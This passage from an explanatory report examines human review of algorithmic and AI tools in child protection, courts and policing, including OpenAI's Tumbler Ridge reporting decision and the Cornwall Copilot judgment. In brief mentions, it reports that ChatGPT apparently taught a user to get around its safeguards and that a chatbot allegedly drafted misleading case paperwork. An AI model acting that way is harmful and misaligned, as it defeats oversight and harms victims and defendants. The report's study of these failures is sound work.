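Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that Google employees had previously classified as child pornography. Google then reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports from platforms. Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) explains that nobody at Google had opened Wilson's attachments. The center forwarded them without opening them either. A police officer then viewed them without a warrant and used what he saw to apply for warrants.

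In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that the officer had gone further than Google's private search, and vacated Wilson's conviction. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote the opinion. Wilson's lawyer told Bloomberg Law that a hash match reveals far less than the picture itself.

Appeals courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open hash-matched files, and Inside Privacy (2021) described growing tension between the courts. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had earlier allowed police to open the files without one. In 2024 the Second Circuit, in *United States v. Maher*, agreed with the Wilson court that police needed a warrant, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

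Platforms should state in each report whether a person viewed the file. If nobody did, police in some states need a warrant before opening it, which takes time while a child may still be living with the abuser. Having an employee look at every file would avoid that delay and might identify some innocent pictures. It would also expose employees to a lot of abuse material and let strangers see private family photographs.

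### The Tumbler Ridge account

Chatbot companies have less settled rules. A user may describe violence because she is writing a novel, playing a role or planning an attack, and she might use the same words in each case.

In June 2025, an 18-year-old in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed them, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted to tell the Canadian police. Others doubted that the messages met the required standard of "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Company leaders decided not to tell the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

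On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people and injured at least 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before apparently shooting herself. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and discovered that she had opened a second account after it banned her first one. The ban had blocked one account but had not warned anyone near her that she might be dangerous.

OpenAI's reviewers also didn't know that local police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. The police didn't have the chats. Someone who had seen both the chats and the police history might have judged the risk very differently, though it is unknown whether that would have prevented the attack.

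In late February OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since changed its criteria and would now report the same account. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* describes the new protocol. The protocol still refers to an "imminent and credible risk", but allows more flexibility to report users who don't mention a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioural specialists help review difficult cases. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

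When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said trained staff would review signs of possible self-harm by a teenager and notify a parent with a linked account if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. This threshold is lower than the one for contacting police, which makes sense because a call from a parent is usually far less frightening than a visit from an officer, although notifying a parent offers little to a teenager who is afraid of that parent.

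Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in April. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to warn police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The same month, a journalist published some of the attacker's conversations. According to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026), they showed that the chatbot had taught her to get around its safeguards. If so, and if the reviewers read those exchanges, they had a more specific warning sign than violent fiction.

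### How low should the threshold be?

The best argument for a lower threshold is the eight months between the flagged chats and the attack. In June, nobody could have shown that the attack was imminent, and people who plan violence have no reason to tell a chatbot when they will act. A rule that requires imminence will therefore tend to exclude early warnings, the ones that leave time for a doctor, a relative or the police to help.

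One argument against reporting every flagged user to the police is that most of them could be harmless. A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its software finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. The company would then have about 10,090 people to consider, and fewer than 1% would be dangerous. If it reported them all, police would visit roughly 10,000 people who had been flagged for harmless reasons such as writing a thriller or venting after a bad day. The Standard reports that OpenAI has said broader alerts could cause unintended harm. Users who expect a police visit may also stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, including some who may have nobody else to tell.

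The decision in June looks easier in hindsight than it was. Reporters examined this account because its owner later killed people. They haven't been able to examine the other accounts that OpenAI's reviewers considered but did not report, and most of those users may never have hurt anyone. To judge the threshold for reporting, an outside body would need to know how many accounts the reviewers read, how many they reported, and what police found in each case. Canada asked OpenAI to re-examine previously flagged cases, and the results could provide some of this information if the company published them.

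Leyton-Brown expects the tighter policy to flag more people wrongly, and argues that society shouldn't leave the rules to private companies. British Columbia's premier said in March that OpenAI would work with the province to seek a national standard. Such a standard could set different thresholds for different actions. A vague but disturbing conversation might justify having a specialist read it, or offering the user a local crisis service, without justifying sending an officer to the user's home.

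A reviewer could also take a step between those two and ask a police contact whether an address has a history of violence or guns. In Tumbler Ridge, this would have brought up the earlier visits. But even by asking, the reviewer gives the police a name. Leyton-Brown points out that innocent people on no-fly lists have struggled to get their names removed, so a standard that allows such enquiries should also specify when the police must delete the names.

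## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Reviewers catch some mistakes and miss many others, and how many they catch depends heavily on what else they know about the case. Most rules on human review assume that reviewers will catch enough. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and agency policies from around the world and concluded that little evidence supports this assumption.

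Green's first objection is that people can't do the reviewing expected of them. They struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The usual remedies don't help much. Explaining a prediction can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

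Green's second objection is that requiring human review can do harm if the review doesn't work, because an agency can adopt a flawed tool and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent overrides. He also argues that before using any tool for important decisions, an agency should justify it in writing, produce evidence that the planned human review works, and get public approval.

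Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments. In two studies of real decisions like the one about Maya's referral, reviewers at American child protection agencies did better than his argument would predict.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, started giving its hotline workers a risk score for most referrals. Two models used the county's records to estimate each child's chance of later being removed from home and of being referred again. The worker saw only the highest result, on a scale from 1 to 20. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

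A fault in the software made some of its live searches wrongly return zeros, so parts of a family's history could drop out of the calculation. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically show hotline workers wrong scores on purpose, so the fault gave them a rare chance to see how workers responded to such errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones on the workers' screens. They excluded referrals that the law required workers to investigate, which left 11,802 referrals.

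Workers investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, so they overrode it about a third of the time. They overrode it more often when the correct score would not have produced the label, but they still investigated 57% of those cases. They would have investigated some of those families anyway, since they investigated about 45% of all the cases in the study both before and after the tool was introduced.

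Workers were better at noticing danger when the score was too low than at recognizing when it was too high, so they protected children from the fault more reliably than they protected families from unnecessary investigations. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except in the highest group.

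In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have displayed. A score could also be a poor estimate of a child's risk when the software worked correctly, and the study can't show how often workers would notice that. The study does offer some evidence that workers' overrides were sensible. After investigations where the displayed score was 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the county itself made that decision, so it doesn't independently confirm that the children were in danger.

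De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so people hired later might do less well. This type of fault was probably also easier to notice, because a worker who opens a file can see, for example, that three earlier referrals were left out of the score. If the model gave too much weight to a parent's use of public benefits, the file would not show it.

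The workers also do not seem to have noticed that the software itself was broken. Reviewers can correct case after case without anyone recognising the common cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, although workers might then have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes two later studies in the county. One, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, found that the tool's own decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. In the other, workers had received little information about the tool, considered it unreliable and made a game of learning how it behaved. Some overrides may therefore have come from general distrust. But workers didn't reject right and wrong scores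 equally often, as they would have if distrust were the only reason.

Green knew of the Allegheny findings but contrasts them with research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The Allegheny study shows that reviewers sometimes catch errors, which is more than Green expects, but not that a county can rely on reviewers alone to deal with a tool's faults.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

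In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a similar tool on 2,832 referrals involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers, led by a supervisor, met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. For each referral, they read out the allegation, looked up the family's records and discussed the case until everyone agreed.

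A computer randomly chose whether each household would have a score available. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the county would remove a child into foster care within two years. Managers encouraged the teams to look at it, but this wasn't required, and workers faced no penalty for ignoring it. The teams' notes recorded a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

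The model's score summarised the family's past and included nothing from the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore get a low score on the day someone reported that an uncle had abused her. The teams knew this, and the trainers had used examples like this to teach them not to base decisions on the score alone.

Grimon and Mills measured harm by linking the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the tool had 21% fewer injury admissions, or about 13 for every 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual 5% standard. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and narrowly met the standard. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the index,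 though most other ways of combining the measures gave similar results. Hospital visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare to be informative.

The tool probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. One of the researchers' checks makes it less likely that the benefit was due to chance. In 11% of the cases assigned to the tool, the team tried to see a score but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the children whose teams had no access.

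The teams didn't achieve this by following the scores. They investigated about 30% of the children with or without the tool, and did not investigate more of those with high scores. But teams with the tool more often chose children who needed attention. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children these teams sent them to see, compared with 6% for the other teams. Teams with the tool also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time slightly more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. That would explain the results, although the notes vary in quality and are only indirect evidence of what the teams were thinking.

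The effects by race are much less certain because only 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the rates were similar. Some of the groups in this comparison may contain as few as 23 children, so a few different decisions could change the figure considerably. Gaps in later harm also appeared to narrow for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for these groups together, but it came from an error in the statistical calculation that Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

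### Would the tool have done better alone?

The trial compared teams that had the tool with teams that didn't, so it tested whether the tool improves people's decisions. It didn't test whether people catch the tool's mistakes, which would require a third group of children whose cases the tool decided alone. That would have been illegal, because some allegations must be investigated whatever the family's history.

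Grimon and Mills therefore modelled the missing group. They took the children whose teams had no tool, ranked them by score, and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%. Where this matched the team's decision, they used the child's actual outcome. Where the team had investigated a child outside the top 30%, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, an assumption that favours the tool. Where the team had not investigated a child in the top 30%, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

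Under realistic assumptions, teams using the tool had better results than the tool alone. But the difference in harm was not statistically significant, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive evidence that people improved the results. The evidence on which families would be investigated is clearer and depends on fewer assumptions. Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them.

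The tool was also a weak comparison, because on its own it would have ignored every new allegation. A model that read the teacher's account of Maya's bruise as well as the family's history might do much better, and the trial doesn't show how people would compare with it.

A second modelled comparison, relevant to policies like Allegheny's, tests a rule that would have forced the county to investigate whenever a child scored 20. Later harm was high among children with that score whom teams without the tool chose not to investigate, so the rule might have helped them. Teams with the tool had already picked out most of the children at risk. Those they did not investigate later came to little more harm than the average child, so the rule would have made little difference.

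The trial was connected to the tool's developers. Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues built the tool, her centre supplied the scores and the random assignments, and she and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme to which the study belongs. Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the developers did not have, which makes it less likely that the connection affected the results. A second trial by an unconnected team would still be valuable. An evaluation of a similar tool in another agency had too little data to measure the tool's effects on children, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

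### New federal money

More agencies may soon provide such evidence. On 28 May, the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF, 2026) announced $6 million to help child welfare agencies try out predictive tools. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation as the recipients. According to StateScoop, each will receive about $600,000 for a three-year pilot, planned to start on 30 September.

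ACF hopes the tools will identify low-risk families whom agencies can safely divert, and so reduce unnecessary entries into foster care. The Colorado trial can't support that hope because only 2% of its children were removed from home, far too few to detect even a large change. A state that gave the score to one hurried worker and required action on high scores would also be using the tool quite differently from the Colorado teams.

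The grants can pay for staff training and evaluation as well as the models. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years, so an agency with a similar budget would have money left to measure how often its staff override wrong scores and how often they override correct ones.

### Overriding without discriminating

In a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some participants received recommendations from a system programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

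Participants followed the AI's advice 55% of the time, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, so they weren't obeying it blindly. EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier written that they "largely ignored" the advice. Even so, they didn't filter out the discrimination. The fair system made their choices less biased by gender, but their own biases still affected what they chose.

A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that review works. A more useful measure is how much more often reviewers override wrong outputs than right ones. In Allegheny County, workers overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels and 34% of all such labels, so they had some ability to tell wrong labels from right ones. Participants in the European experiment overrode the advice more often, but at about the same rate (45%) whether it was fair or not.

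They also had a harder task in one respect, because a recommendation to hire a particular man may look reasonable and the discrimination may appear only over many decisions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five job candidates for interview. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, and names or affiliations signalled their race. When simulated AI recommendations were biased, people's choices reflected the bias. Nothing in the applications could prove a recommendation wrong, whereas an Allegheny worker could open the file and find the missing history.

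In interviews after the European experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override. A council should expect the same from supervisors reviewing risk scores. If it wants them to question scores that rest heavily on a family's poverty, it has to tell them to, and also monitor for such scores itself.

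No one in these studies had to check a written draft. Comparing a draft with a recording is a different task from judging a score, so a council can't use the catch rates from Allegheny to predict how many errors its social workers will find in AI-written notes.

### What makes review work

Reviewers need the original evidence. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared the risk ratings that caseworkers entered on a form with the notes they wrote about the same child protection investigations in Washington State. Caseworkers entered "No Risk" for the home's safety in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and "No Risk" for basic resources in 22.6% of cases where the notes said the family lacked them. Some of these differences may have innocent explanations, such as a change in the family's circumstances between the two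 entries. But a reviewer who saw only the ratings wouldn't know the differences existed.

The original evidence for a drafted note is the recording or, if there isn't one, the transcript. If the council has deleted both before a second reviewer reads the note, she can check only whether it sounds plausible. An explanation from the software can't replace the recording or transcript, because there is evidence that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

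The reviewer also needs time to use that evidence. Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency where caseworkers had to repair problems caused by the agency's tools, in addition to their ordinary work and under the same deadlines. In Colorado, almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, such as those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. The long discussions may not have caused the benefit, since harder cases take longer. Still, a five-minute limit would have cut short discussions of the cases where the tool seemed to help.

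Reviewers need the practical freedom to override the AI as well as the formal authority. Workers in Allegheny needed a supervisor's approval to set aside mandatory labels, but they still set aside a third of them, which suggests that supervisors were willing to agree. Managers can check whether their own reviewers have the same freedom by asking how long approval takes and how often supervisors refuse it.

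It probably helps if reviewers form a view before they see the output. Green cites experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised, without realising it. The Colorado teams heard the whole allegation before anyone opened the score, though the trial didn't test whether the order mattered. A similar habit could help with drafts. Before opening the summary of the teacher's call, the person who took the call could spend about a minute writing down the three things she most needs the supervisor to know: the bruise, the fall at football, and what Maya said about Dan. She would then be much more likely to notice that the summary doesn't mention football.

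A council can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting a known number of errors in their work. A trainer takes copies of real drafts and adds the kinds of faults that AI tools produce, such as a dropped "not", a child's words under her mother's name, or a missing injury. Reviewers check these copies among their other work, and the trainer withdraws them before they can reach a case record. Staff should know that tests happen, but not which drafts contain them. Some copies should have no planted faults, because otherwise the test couldn't distinguish a careful reviewer from one who rejects every draft.

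The council needs a fair number of tests to estimate how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. These figures are good enough to compare two ways of checking across a whole department, but one social worker will rarely see enough tests to be judged fairly. Ranking staff by their results would also encourage them to look for the tests and pay less attention to ordinary drafts.

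Finally, the council should log each override with the output as displayed, the reviewer's earlier view, her final decision and her reason. Researchers could study the Allegheny fault only because someone had kept the displayed scores, which nobody could recreate afterwards. If ten workers in one month give as their reason that a score left out earlier referrals, a manager can ask the developer to look for a fault without waiting for a research project.

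New staff need some practice without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers who started after the tool was introduced would ever learn to read the raw records as well as those who started before. A council could have trainees write some visit notes themselves, then compare them with the tool's drafts.

### Checking 1,000 drafts

A hypothetical example illustrates the value of a second check. Suppose a council's tool writes 1,000 notes, of which 30 contain a serious error. Social workers check every draft and catch 60% of these errors, leaving 12. A second reviewer then checks every draft against its recording, without relying on the first check, and catches 60% of the remaining errors, leaving about five.

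If she assumes instead that the social worker has already checked the drafts, she might skim each one for two minutes and find almost nothing. The council could still say that two people approved each record, but nearly 12 serious errors would remain.

Suppose also that writing a note by hand takes an hour, the tool's draft takes no staff time, and a proper check takes 15 minutes.

| Arrangement | Hours spent checking | Serious errors left | Hours still saved |
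|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 30 | 1,000 |
| One proper check | 250 | 12 | 750 |
| Two independent checks | 500 | About 5 | 500 |
| One proper check, then a two-minute skim | 283 | Nearly 12 | 717 |

Even with two proper checks, the tool saves half the original time. But the second check is less efficient, taking about 35 hours for each serious error it removes, compared with about 14 for the first.

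The example overstates how much a second reviewer would catch, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the 30 errors are false statements, which a reviewer catches 90% of the time, and half are omissions, which she catches 30% of the time. The first reviewer still finds 18 and misses 12, but more than ten of those 12 are omissions. A second reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses would leave seven or eight errors instead of five, even if she worked independently. She would catch more if she listened to the recording first, listed the important facts, and then looked for them in the draft.

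Two independent readers can also help estimate how many errors exist. If they read the same uncorrected drafts separately, each finds 18 serious errors, and 11 of those are the same, then multiplying 18 by 18 and dividing by 11 gives an estimate of about 30 in total. If the second reader copies the first, all 18 will match and the estimate will be 18, which implies that they missed none. Perfect agreement may therefore mean that only one of them did any checking. The estimate is also too low when some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the council should treat it as a minimum.

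A council that doesn't have 250 hours for a second check of every note could recheck only some of them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 notes will feed into child protection conferences or court statements, and these contain 10 of the 30 serious errors. The first check misses four of the 10. A second check of those 100 notes takes 25 hours and finds two or three more, which is about 10 hours for each error removed, compared with 35 if all 1,000 notes were rechecked. The other 900 notes would still contain eight serious errors, and the council would have to watch for anyone later copying those errors into a conference report.

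## Who is accountable when a reviewed decision is wrong?

Some of the errors that reviewers miss will affect a decision. In Maya's case, the summary of the teacher's call might leave out the fall at football, the person who took the call might approve it, and the supervisor might open an investigation that finds nothing. People would then ask who is accountable. They could be asking who has to explain the decision, who may face discipline, who pays for the harm, or who has to stop it from happening again. In an English council, the answers look roughly like this:

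| | Explains | Faces discipline | Pays | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | What she saw, checked and approved | Yes, from her employer and the profession's regulator | Rarely, unless she is self-employed | Corrects the record and reports the fault |
| Manager | Why she accepted the work, and how much time she allowed for checking | Yes, if she neglected to supervise | Rarely | Changes workloads and checks |
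| Council | Why it chose the tool and how it tested it | Regulators can fine it or order changes | Usually, if a court awards compensation | Corrects every copy, and reconfigures or stops using the tool |
| Supplier | How the product works, as far as the contract requires | No professional regulator | Only if the contract or the law makes it liable | Fixes the product |
| Regulator | Its own findings | Imposes it on others | No | Can order others to act |

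The practitioner risks the most personally but has the least power over the software. Even if she apologises to Maya's mother and accepts a warning, the tool will still leave things out of the next call.

Managers are still accountable for work they delegate. An immigration tribunal recently told solicitors that anyone who delegates work remains responsible for supervising it and ensuring its accuracy. According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives...*, a solicitor who fails to warn staff about using non-specialist AI for legal research will probably be referred to a professional body. The rule applies to lawyers, but a social work manager who knows her team drafts with AI is in much the same position.

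Suppliers are harder to hold accountable. ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?* summarises a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory in which Natalie Byrom argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology companies by default. The family has no contract with the supplier, so a council that wants the supplier to explain a fault, hand over logs or fix the product by a certain date needs to put that in its own contract.

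### The Cornwall judgment

Family court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use transcription tools, according to a lecture that the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) published in April. Five months later, a judge in Truro had to decide how much weight to give such a document.

In *Cornwall Council v M and F* (2026, EWFC 306), the council wanted care orders for three children. The court had already found that the parents had subjected the two older children and another sibling to extensive physical abuse. The mother had since returned to her country of origin, and the father, who was likely to be deported, wanted relatives there to bring up the children. An independent social worker had written five assessments of the parents and relatives. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments for court?*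 (2026) points out that commissioning such an expert takes time and money, and that courts usually give the expert's conclusions considerable weight compared with those of the council's own social workers.

Her first report didn't mention AI. She later explained that she had used Microsoft Copilot to organise information and help with drafting. She said it had not produced evidence, done any analysis or formed conclusions. She also said that she had reviewed and verified everything and kept full professional responsibility for the report.

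Two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafts. One comment recommended a draft half as long because it would probably stand up better to questioning in court. Another praised a passage for its measured tone. Anyone who read the reports through before filing them should have noticed these comments. When she gave evidence in person, she said that Copilot had generated one entire report from her notes, but maintained that the opinions were hers.

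Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI Use* (2026) describes how Judge Flexman considered an expert's use of AI under the family court rules. The rules require experts to identify anyone else who carried out a test, examination or interview for the report, and to confirm that the report gives their true and complete professional opinions. The judge thought that using AI could resemble involving a third party, depending on what the AI did, although the rules were not written with AI in mind.

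He described a sliding scale from acceptable to unacceptable use. He had no significant concern about using Copilot, within a closed system, to transcribe conversations and correct spelling and grammar. He considered it much riskier to have Copilot write a whole report from notes. His view matched guidance published in January 2026 by the Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses. The guidance classes generating a report's substantive content as high risk and suggests that experts tell their instructing solicitors before doing it.

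The judge accepted that the notes were her own, and that it can be hard to distinguish help with presentation from authorship. But Copilot had produced the analysis as well as the layout and subheadings, and the report's language differed markedly from how she spoke in court. He also concluded from the stray comments that human oversight had been inadequate.

The court did not feel able to place significant weight on her evidence. AI was only part of the reason. The judge also found that her written and spoken evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought. The reports had other faults, and it was unclear whether these came from Copilot or from her notes. So the judgment doesn't establish how much less weight a court would give a careful expert's evidence because AI had written it up from sound notes.

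By claiming full responsibility, she told the court whom to blame, but the court needed her to explain how she had got from her notes to her conclusions. The report couldn't show this because Copilot had written its analysis. Other people were also affected, since time and money had gone into the assessments and the judge had less reliable evidence about relatives who might have offered the children a home.

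Civil courts may soon have stricter rules on this. On 29 October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that experts declare any use of AI that generated or influenced the substance of a report, with enough information for others to scrutinise it (Gowling WLG's *AI In Court*, 2026). Ordinary witnesses would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements (Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents*, 2026). Neither proposal would apply to Maya's case, because the family courts have their own rules. If the family courts copied the rule for ordinary witnesses, a council social worker whose software had drafted her statement couldn't honestly sign the declaration, however carefully she had checked the draft.

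### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest person operating it, even if that person had little control over what it did. Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and the system's reputation survives, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

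One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and they reduced the emergency cooling. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel was misleading.

Social workers who check AI drafts could end up in the same position. Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warns that the UK doesn't regulate the underlying models, so frontline professionals may be taking on risks they can't necessarily assess or tackle. The people her colleagues interviewed accepted full responsibility for their tools anyway.

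Social workers are also accountable to their regulator, Social Work England, which requires them to keep accurate records of how they reach decisions. It can issue a warning, restrict or suspend someone's practice, or remove them from the register. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) writes that professionals in any field are ultimately responsible for what an AI tool produces for them, and that failing to verify it can lead to a referral to their regulator. *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* (2025), from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), tells members to check outputs carefully and warns that using AI without their employer's specific permission could expose them to "much greater risk" if something went wrong. Professional Social Work, the association's magazine, has reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that inaccurate AI-generated notes could bring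 "professional or legal repercussions". That warning doesn't show how often employers or the regulator have disciplined anyone for such notes.

A good reply to Elish is that if blame is spread over a worker, a manager, a council and a software company, each can point to the others, and nobody has a strong reason to read the draft. Families also need a person they can question. A lawyer can ask a social worker in court why she thought a child was unsafe, but can't usefully ask the software. On this view, a named professional must remain answerable, even though this is sometimes hard on her.

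The Cornwall case supports the reply because the independent social worker took the blame for something within her control. She had chosen to generate a report with Copilot, and she could have found its comments by reading her own documents.

A council employee may have far less control. She didn't buy the tool, she may have no recording to check, and her manager may have filled the time it saved with more visits. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same evidence, time and authority would probably have caught the error. If so, it is reasonable to hold the reviewer responsible. If not, disciplining her won't protect the next family. The planted errors described earlier can help answer this question. If most of a department's reviewers miss the same kind of omission, a manager will have trouble arguing that one of them was careless.

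The supervisor probably passes the test in the case of the missing football match, because nothing in the summary could have alerted her. The person who took the call heard about the match and approved a note that left it out, so she is more accountable. But if she had only two minutes to check each note, whoever set her workload is accountable too. And if the tool often drops innocent explanations, the council should have discovered that in testing, before using it on families' cases. Victoria's privacy regulator reasoned similarly when it held the department responsible for the report about the doll.

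The professional's name can still stay on the record. She can be held accountable for the checks she was able to make, and the council for the conditions in which she made them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a model to score applications for the risk that they were wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. An official had to review the highest-scoring applications by hand, but received no information about why they had scored so highly.

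That official couldn't do much of a review. If she had known that nationality had raised the score, she could have objected that it was no evidence of fraud. If she had known that an income figure had raised it, she could have checked the figure. She had only an unexplained warning, which gave her a reason to search the family's papers until she found something wrong.

There was often something to find, because a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could mean a family had to repay a whole year's benefit or more. Many parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often couldn't get an answer. Some eventually received their files with page after page blacked out.

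In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The privacy regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data about nationality. Ministers took political responsibility and taxpayers funded the compensation, but only years after families had lost their savings and, in some cases, their homes.

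The model wasn't the only cause of the scandal, or even clearly the main one. The repayment rules caused much of the harm, and officials also began group investigations without the model. Still, having a person look at each flagged case gave families very little protection when that person couldn't see why it had been flagged.

A supervisor who sees only "17" beside Maya's name has the same problem. Social Work England's *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025) raises concerns that some tools' output is opaque. Maya's mother can't effectively challenge a score if the supervisor who acted on it can't say what it was based on.

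### Why police forces were told to pause

In October 2026, police forces in England and Wales were advised to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Alex Murray, who heads the Police.AI centre, said forces needed to slow down and assess systems properly before using them for this work (Thorne, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases*).

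West Midlands Police relied on a false statement from Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters attending a match in November 2025. Copilot had described disorder at an earlier match that never took place. James Arrowsmith, a partner at Browne Jacobson, says the false statement undermined the whole decision-making process.

A case in Derbyshire is potentially more serious, though the allegations are unproven. A detective there is suspended and under criminal investigation over claims that AI was used to create evidential material. The detective allegedly told a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Prosecutors have not charged the detective. Several rape convictions are under review.

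If the allegations are true, the chatbot did what the user wanted, and a reviewer checking the paperwork for mistakes might have found nothing odd unless she had also seen the instructions.

Police are still pursuing AI despite the pause. Police.AI is developing tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots beginning in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027.

### What a record must contain

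Thorne lists the questions a defence lawyer might ask about AI-assisted evidence. Was AI used, what information did it receive, and what did it produce? Did someone check every claim against the original evidence? Did anyone add, remove or alter anything? Is there a complete record of the exchange?

Nobody can reliably answer these questions afterwards by going back to the software. If a user asks a language model how it reached an answer, it may generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened. Repeating the request doesn't work either. Libertarian Guide's *N.Y. Court Opines on Use of AI by Experts* describes a New York financial dispute in which an expert had checked his calculations with Copilot but couldn't recall what he had typed. The accountancy body AICPA & CIMA reports that the judge tried to reproduce the calculations with various queries and got a slightly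 different answer each time.

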